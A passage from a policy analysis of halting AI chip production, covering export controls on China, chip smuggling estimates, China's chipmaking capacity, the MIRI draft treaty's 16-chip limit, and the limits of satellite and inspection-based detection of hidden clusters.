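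Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a violator would have to hide. Suppose the forbidden model needs 300,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the pause. The table shows how long it would take before a smaller, hidden cluster was enough.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 5 |
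| 2-fold | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5-fold | 8 | 14 |
| 1.4-fold | 10 | 17 |

Threefold a year is at the low end of current estimates of algorithmic progress. At that rate, the pause would last about three years if inspectors could find only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and about five if they could find clusters as small as 1,000. If they could find only the larger clusters, a ten-year pause would have to slow algorithmic progress to about 1.4-fold a year. Some slowdown is likely, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. A ten-year pause is therefore possible, but only with much slower algorithmic progress or very thorough inspections.

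### AI research on inference-only chips

Holliday told Nautilus that AI could not improve itself by training new models on inference-only chips. However, existing models running on those chips could still do research by proposing better algorithms and writing the code for experiments. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that a country's inference capacity has become one of the main influences on how fast it innovates in AI. If these models found a way to train with a tenth of the computing, an evader would need to hide only a tenth of the chips.

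Inference also takes up a growing part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and its developers then adjust the weights to favour whatever worked. An evader could run the attempts on permitted chips and use a small hidden cluster only to update the weights, provided the permitted chips accepted the new weights. Hardwired chips would not accept them, but could still produce text for training another model.

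Without further training, AI could also become more capable in ways other than running longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by having it try a problem many times or use software tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules.

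One response is to monitor what people do with the models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would check every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Because inference takes few chips, the software would be reliable only if it ran on virtually all relevant clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett similarly expects that governments would have to monitor even small clusters if catastrophically dangerous models already existed.

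A less intrusive option is to approve only models that refuse to help with such research. Users can often train refusals out of an ordinary model, but they could not change the weights of a model hardwired into a chip. The refusals would still have to withstand clever prompts, and the rules would also have to cover add-ons that could weaken them. Even a fully cooperative model would need training-capable chips to test most of its ideas, so inference-only chips would speed up secret research but would not be enough on their own.

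### Ending AI chips but keeping phones and cars

Ending AI chip production completely would avoid the problem of designing a safe AI chip. Fabs could still make processors for phones, laptops and cars, some of them on the same production lines. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, it is feasible to check that those lines make no AI chips, and AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than ordinary computer processors.

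Inspectors would need a definition of an AI chip. US export controls classify chips by their total performance, their performance relative to their size, and whether the seller markets them for data centres. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also be a useful sign, since phones and most cars do not use it. But a ban on HBM would not cover every AI chip. The American company Cerebras makes a wafer-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, and customers can train models on it.

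Gaming graphics cards are the most likely substitute for AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so by that measure 60,000 of them match 10,000 H100s. The number needed would be considerably higher in practice, because the gaming cards have less memory and much slower connections. But Nvidia and its competitors sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year. The United States has restricted exports of the 4090 to China since 2023. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice anyone pooling gaming cards on a large scale, but warn that preventing it could seriously intrude on privacy.

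Governments could cap the speed of gaming cards, which would hurt gamers but require no surveillance of them. Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that a world facing this problem would probably modify its phone and laptop chips so that they could not train AI. One reader objected that such locks would let others control what people do with their own computers. Phones already run small AI models, so the change would also be technically difficult, for the same reasons that an inference-only chip is. Self-driving cars present a similar problem, since their main processors are AI chips.

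A halt to AI chip production seems workable against large projects if it covers powerful graphics cards. It would do less to stop small groups if training came to need so little compute that ordinary computers could handle it.

### Ending all advanced chips

Closing every advanced fab would be the easiest kind of halt to verify, because inspectors would only have to confirm that certain machines were off. They would not need to examine chip designs or guess how a buyer might use a chip.

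It is difficult to decide which chips count as advanced. Manufacturers made powerful AI chips before they used EUV machines, so the obvious rule, banning only chips made with EUV, would miss some powerful ones. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips, again assuming 40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and a site that draws twice as much power as its chips.

| Chip | Released | Made with EUV? | Chips for a 10^26 FLOP run in a year | Power of the site |
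|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | No | 63,000 | 38 megawatts |
| A100 | 2020 | No | 25,000 | 20 megawatts |
| H100 | 2022 | Yes | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |

If governments banned only EUV lithography, a developer could still use A100s, but would need about three times as many chips and twice as much electricity as with H100s. Using V100s would take eight times as many chips as using H100s, which a large company could still afford. To make frontier training impractical, a ban would have to cover even older manufacturing processes or limit how many chips the older fabs could make.

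A total halt would also have to cover deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation of lithography equipment. ASML does not have a monopoly on these, and Fithian says China can build them, although it still needs some foreign components. Inspectors would have to visit many more factories, most of which make chips unrelated to AI. A total halt is therefore simple to check only at the most advanced fabs, where a narrower ban would already stop most AI chips.

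### What "permanent" could mean

None of these halts would erase the knowledge of how to make chips. Thousands of engineers have it, and companies keep designs, patents and manuals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes the same point about knowledge of AI, which "cannot be uninvented" once it has spread.

A government can pass a law with no end date, but the law lasts only as long as later governments keep it. Dismantling the chip factories would make a ban more durable, because anyone who wanted to restart production would have to rebuild them first, which would give inspectors time to notice and respond. The ban could last indefinitely if inspectors always detected rebuilding in time and governments were always willing to stop it.

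The three halts differ greatly in how much warning they give. During a hardwired pause, the fabs, staff and EUV machines would still be working. A government that seized a fab could have new training-capable chips within months if it also had an old Nvidia design, memory and packaging. If only AI chip production had ended, the government would have to restart HBM production, but the most advanced fabs would still be running to make phone chips. Only ending production of all advanced chips would let the machines decay, the suppliers close and the engineers retire without successors.

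Holliday calls the hardwired pause "temporary but durable", which suits a plan that leaves the industry intact. Leaving it intact would weaken a ban meant to last for generations, because every new government would inherit factories that could resume making AI chips within a year.

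## Whether a banned chip industry could be rebuilt

If governments halted chip production, a state that still wanted AI chips would have to smuggle them or learn to make them without foreign suppliers. China has been doing both since October 2022, when the United States began restricting Chinese access to AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are the closest real test of a halt, because they target a rich and technically advanced country that badly wants the chips.

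### What the United States restricted

The first rules covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 (McGuire 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). They also covered many chipmaking tools. China already could not buy EUV machines, because the Netherlands had blocked their export since 2019 under American pressure (AI Futures Project, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

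Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower connections, which the rules still allowed. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance relative to a chip's size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the department also extended the rules to more tools and countries. In December 2024, the department restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

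After that, the policy changed direction several times. In April 2025, the department began requiring licences even for Nvidia's H20, which complied with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half of equivalent American sales. Beijing approved only some imports, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments as stalled in spring 2026.

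Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rules did not clearly forbid this, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to serve Chinese customers. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

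At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a customer would need eleven such rentals for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The rule counts linked data centres together, but customers might hide the links. Tang and Tran had warned months earlier that customers could split their work among many small rentals, and that catching them would require lower thresholds and closer monitoring of ordinary cloud users.

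### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing and enough to complete sixteen training runs a year the size of Grok 4's.

Epoch AI reached this range by combining two estimates. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. Their medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling.

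Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest prosecution involves servers from the American company Super Micro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that three men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of the servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The men allegedly forged documents and set up dummy equipment to fool auditors. Inspectors enforcing a ban would therefore have to check that the chips in a data centre were real, as well as count them.

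Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate is 29 times Otto and Koopmanschap's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents for an enforceable pause. But the smuggled chips went to many different buyers, and Chinese law does not forbid selling them. A worldwide ban would make the trade illegal in China too and would probably give inspectors access that American officials do not have.

China may have gained even more from the processors that TSMC made for Chinese firms. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of the controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these processors and performed about 60% as well as an H100 in tests by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. If all the processors worked, they would match about 870,000 H100s.

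The memory for these chips also came from abroad. The United States announced its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in between. Including earlier shipments and other suppliers, China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. A government planning to halt chip production would have to avoid giving buyers a similar warning.

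### What China can make itself

The table compares China's position in 2026 with that of the world's leading suppliers. Chipmakers name each generation of their processes by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.

| | China | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chips in volume production | About 7 nm | 2 nm (TSMC) |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines | About 5 planned for the year | About 130 a year (ASML) |
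| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | In commercial use since 2019 (ASML) |
| High-bandwidth memory | No volume production | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia released four years earlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

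That would still be a lot of computing for someone trying to break a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a production target of roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips for 2026. If each chip is worth half an H100, they could complete about nine training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two such runs a year. But the data centre uses older Ascend chips, many of which probably contain processors made by TSMC, so it is weak evidence of what China can build alone.

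Production also depends on foreign equipment. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints its 7 nm chips on ASML's DUV machines, passing each wafer through several times to get finer patterns. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, but a small project could tolerate that. Nvidia's A100 was a 7 nm chip, and 25,000 of them can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. If 60 fit on a wafer and only a fifth worked, making 25,000 would take about 2,100 wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month in late 2025, so 2,100 wafers would be less than two days' output.

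Chinese toolmakers are replacing some of the foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that they supplied 35% of the tools Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. They supplied only 18% of the lithography machines, mostly for older kinds of chip. A state-owned company in Shanghai has started making immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a thin layer of water. These machines reportedly resemble a model ASML introduced in 2008 and still need many Japanese parts.

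Memory is the tightest constraint. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*), although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Under a ban on AI chips, HBM factories would therefore be at least as important to inspect as the fabs that make processors.

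### How long a Chinese EUV machine would take

In early 2025, a government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype that produces EUV light. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that former ASML engineers helped build it, partly with components from used machines. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, yet the prototype did not become public until Reuters reported it in December 2025. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

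Commercial production would take much longer. The AI Futures Project compares the prototype with demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began producing 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives a date between 2037 and 2039. A second method counts from the start of serious work. The industry outside China took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, which gives a date between 2038 and 2044 for China if it started between 2015 and 2021. For domestic DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips commercially, the same two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

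ASML's history alone is a weak basis for a forecast. China can skip approaches that ASML tried and abandoned, hire experienced engineers, and use AI to speed up the research. But ASML had world-leading suppliers and customers. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One Chinese group's light source produces about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's.

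A secret AI project would not have to wait for commercial production, though. It could accept a slow machine and a high failure rate, because it would need thousands of chips rather than millions. If only a tenth of the chips worked, making 8,000 H100-class processors would take about 1,300 wafers. The important date for a ban is therefore when the machine can first print usable chips, possibly years before it could be profitable.

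### Why Chinese models are only months behind

China's shortage of chips has had a much smaller effect on its AI models. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead, because American companies wait longer before releasing their best models.

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, including a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges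 with Anthropic's models.

Chinese developers also save money by waiting. They can buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new and concentrate on methods that have already worked elsewhere. If the leaders stopped, followers would have to find more of these methods themselves.

If a 16-fold shortage of chips delays a country by 13 months, as estimated, a tenfold shortage would delay it by about 11 months, and even a thousandfold shortage would delay it by less than three years. But those figures come from a period when computing and algorithms were both improving very quickly, so a country that was behind could soon reach the leader's earlier position. If a halt stopped the growth in computing and slowed research, the same shortage would cause a much longer delay.

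It is less clear whether China could train frontier models entirely on its own chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if the claim is true, the chips may have contained foreign memory or processors.

### Whether a worldwide halt would hold better

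McGuire sees Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work, and the hardware figures largely support him. After four years of restrictions, China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and its allies, and it makes them with machines it cannot yet replace. If partial controls had this effect, a halt that nearly every government enforced should be much more effective.

Critics argue that the controls encouraged China to become self-sufficient. Chinese state media describe the industry's progress in similar terms. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. China wanted independence long before 2022. It founded its main lithography company in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. But the controls gave its toolmakers customers. Chinese fabs had avoided domestic lithography machines while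 they could buy better ones from ASML, and toolmakers need working fabs to find and fix faults in their machines.

If a worldwide halt closed all advanced fabs, toolmakers would have few customers and nowhere to test their machines. If it stopped only AI chip production, Chinese fabs could keep improving domestic tools by making phone chips, and could later use those tools to make AI chips.

Evasion would also be harder than it has been for China. Smugglers could no longer divert some of the millions of new chips made each year, although they could still steal or buy old ones. Developers would have no new frontier models to copy. American officials could not keep loosening the rules in trade negotiations without breaking the agreement.

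The export controls were an easier test in one important respect, however, because the United States and its allies denied chips to a rival while continuing to make and use them. Under a worldwide halt, they would have to give up the chips too. If they changed their minds, they would have much less rebuilding to do, because they already have the designs, the engineers and the EUV machines.

China could also resume making A100-class processors within months if a halt left its imported DUV machines in working order, and a stockpile of memory would let it turn those processors into AI chips. Developing replacements for the machines might take a decade or more, but a halt would gain that time only if inspectors removed or disabled them.

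## Finding and watching the chips that already exist

A halt to chip production would still leave tens of millions of working AI chips. Governments would also have to find these chips and supervise, disable or destroy them.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installing chips takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running by then. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the total a year later was roughly 31 million.

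Waiting would make the search harder. In July 2026 the *New York Times* said the number of AI chips was on course to grow tenfold by the end of 2028 (quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*).

Most AI chips belong to known companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of these chips investigators can trace. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) Of the 20.2 million chips they count, apparently meaning H100-equivalents, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

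Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete about 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. The missing chips are very unlikely to all be in one place, but a million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that American companies often build data centres abroad, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had mapped sites with 15% of the chip stock. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025. By September 2026, the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

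According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find data centers through news, company announcements and satellite images, and estimate their size partly from building permits. Governments have legal powers and their own satellites, so they could presumably map much more than a research group can from public sources. But Epoch AI's data are a poor guide to small sites, because the 99 sites in its *Data centers* average about 200 megawatts each, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

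China's chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's two analysts reached nearly the same number independently, one by adding up the supply and the other by working out how much computing power China's models require, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude. If China declared two million chips under a treaty, outsiders couldn't tell from such estimates whether it had declared them all.

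### How long the chips would last

AI hardware generally lasts for several years, Epoch AI notes, but the exact lifetime is controversial.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 model gives some idea of how often chips fail. The company reported in 2024 that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times during 54 days of training with 16,384 H100s, which corresponds to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure may be lower, although it could rise as chips age. The table shows how many of 31 million H100-equivalents would remain at different failure rates if nobody replaced them.

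| Chips that fail each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 million | 6.7 million |
| 9% | 12 million | 1.8 million |
| 20% | 3.3 million | 38,000 |

Even in the last case, someone who managed to gather all the surviving chips could almost complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year. Governments that wanted the existing chips gone within a decade would have to destroy them.

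Old chips would also stay worth running for longer if there were no newer ones to compete with. An H100 and its supporting equipment use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners would have a reason to keep the chip running as long as its work was worth more than that, and a shortage of chips would make the work more valuable.

### What gaming cards add

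These totals leave out consumer graphics cards. If gamers own 150 million fairly recent cards that average a thirtieth of an H100's speed, those cards add up to 5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the AI chip stock. The card count and average speed are both rough assumptions.

Gaming cards are much less useful for training than this suggests. They sit in millions of homes, and home internet connections are far too slow to make them work as one system, so a developer would have to collect them first.

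### The MIRI draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe in detail how governments could bring existing chips under control. The text resembles the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and the US and Chinese governments could each veto its decisions.

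| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

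The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and better algorithms will make smaller runs more powerful. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27.

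Governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Companies could still own and use their chips, for example to run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller groups of chips would have to move to sites that inspectors could cover. Owners would have to treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could declare a chip broken and then secretly repair it.

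Inspectors would work at the declared sites, at least at first, because today's chips have no secure built-in monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect that it would take another two to five years to develop. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched the description. As in the draft on the book's website, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

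The treaty would let factories keep making AI chips, but only if inspectors could track each one to a declared site. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and AI chips.

To find secret sites, members would rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. They could also request a challenge inspection, which would oblige a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. Challenge inspections would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious. This is a serious weakness because those two countries have most of the chips and the most reason to suspect each other.

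Enforcement would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in any country, including one that had never joined. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment.

Even if chips were well supervised, a government could expel the inspectors and start training. If OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could all work together at 40% utilisation, they could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days, leaving other countries very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They mention stronger safeguards, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips. Destroying the chips and the factories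 would give other countries much more warning.

### What 16 chips could train

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year (1.25 × 10^22 each). Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which gives about 5 × 10^23. The table shows how long 16 unmonitored H100s would take to reach each limit.

| Training run | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
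|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (needs approval) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for older models) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

The 16-chip limit is therefore strong protection against someone who trains a new model from scratch. It is weaker against someone who starts with an open-weight model, because 16 chips could exceed the limit on further training within months. Limited memory would make this harder. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for ordinary training of a model with about 80 billion parameters, and the top open-weight models are several times larger. But some techniques adjust only a small part of a model and need much less memory.

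The same 16 chips could also run a copy of a top open-weight model, so the limit would not contain a model that was dangerous even as a single copy.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a year of training on 16 H100s could match today's 10^24 FLOP models after about 18 months, and Grok 4 after about seven years. If the ban slowed the fall to a factor of 1.4 each year, matching Grok 4 would take about 23 years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might have to lower the limit, for instance to 8 H100-equivalents. At the faster rate, halving the limit would offset only about eight months of progress.

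Someone could also try to combine several groups of 16 chips. Doing 10^24 FLOP of training in a year takes 80 H100s, or five such groups. The treaty would forbid linking the groups and would restrict research into training over slow connections. That research could make scattered chips nearly as useful as a single cluster.

The rules could also cover gaming cards, because the treaty's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI. The 16-chip limit counts memory as well as speed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so an internet café with 54 of them could exceed the limit and need inspectors.

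### Supervising, tracking and searching

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: making sure supervised chips do nothing forbidden, bringing every new chip under supervision, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each problem, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the scale of computing below which a method stops working. They consider only what is technically possible and leave out legal obstacles and gaming graphics cards.

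There is no obvious point at which supervision stops working. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check each one and, as a last resort, cut off the power. A lower limit means more sites and higher costs, but it does not make any single site harder to check.

Tracking new chips is also feasible while so few factories can make them, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. If dangerous training came to need far less computing, a secret factory might make chips good enough for it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the small clusters inspectors would by then be looking for.

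Finding undeclared chips therefore becomes impossible first. A production halt would help, because inspectors could search the existing stock without new chips adding to it. Hidden chips would also wear out. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a secret cluster of 10,000 would shrink to about 3,900 in ten years. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, a year of chip failures would offset only about one month of that progress.

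### Where detection fails

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their size and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to verify AI agreements, because permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building with the same floor area. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

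The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records are less decisive. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads. If utilities cooperate, the records can give inspectors a list of places to visit. A 100-kilowatt cluster is harder to find this way because it uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

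The next table compares the breaking points with Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering existing chips. The assumptions are about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and, as before, 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Training FLOP in a year | Can satellites find it? | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes | Day 1 |
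| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^26 | Usually | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1.3 × 10^25 | Unreliably | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 1.3 × 10^24 | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 × 10^23 | No | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1 kilowatt | 1.3 × 10^22 | No | Never |

The satellite evidence makes the timetable look optimistic, but the timetable relies mainly on methods other than satellites. A government can require owners to declare the chips on its territory, compare the declarations with sales records, question technicians and search buildings. These methods could plausibly find most clusters of 100 chips, because the chips are expensive and the sellers keep accounts.

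They work much less well if the government is hiding the chips. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That range includes the 40,000 H100s that could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a year. A run a hundred times larger would take 4 million, several times the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. At present, inspectors have a good chance of preventing a secret project far beyond the 2025 frontier, but could not be sure of preventing one that matched it.

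Large secret projects also need many staff, any of whom might inform on them. The smaller sites that satellites miss have fewer potential informants and leave fewer records.

More efficient chips would also make detection harder, because a site could do more training with the same power. Freezing chip development does little to slow the growth of computing, but it would prevent this problem.

### How intrusive inspections would have to be

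If only data centres of 10 megawatts or more mattered, inspections would barely affect ordinary people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centres worldwide in 2023, probably an undercount. A team that visited one site a week could cover about 50 a year, so 27 teams could visit all 1,325 in a year. Even with several times as many data centres, plus the factories and cryptocurrency mines that resemble them, a few hundred teams would probably be enough. Companies would worry about trade secrets and armed forces about military secrets, and the MIRI draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites.

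Inspectors would have to visit many more sites if a single rack of chips mattered. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips that together are about as fast as 180 H100s, so it could perform more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, twice the treaty's limit for new models. Such a rack could be in a university, a hospital or a small company. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts. Visiting each of them once a year would take up to 600 teams. Millions of other business premises use similar amounts of power, and visiting one million of them once a year would take 20,000 teams.

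Governments would have to track AI chips with a register of every sale, resale and repair, rewards for informants, and powers to search business premises. Owners of the chips would lose a good deal of privacy, but most people would not, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000.

If single machines mattered, satellites and electricity records would not help find them. One server with eight H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, and a gaming computer with one RTX 4090 about 2 × 10^21. Governments would have to register powerful graphics cards, put monitoring software on privately owned computers or search homes. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

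## Better algorithms and bans on research

Inspectors can find large clusters of chips but not small ones, so a ban on advanced AI weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a forbidden project needs. How long the ban lasts therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether governments can slow that improvement by restricting research.

### How fast algorithms improve

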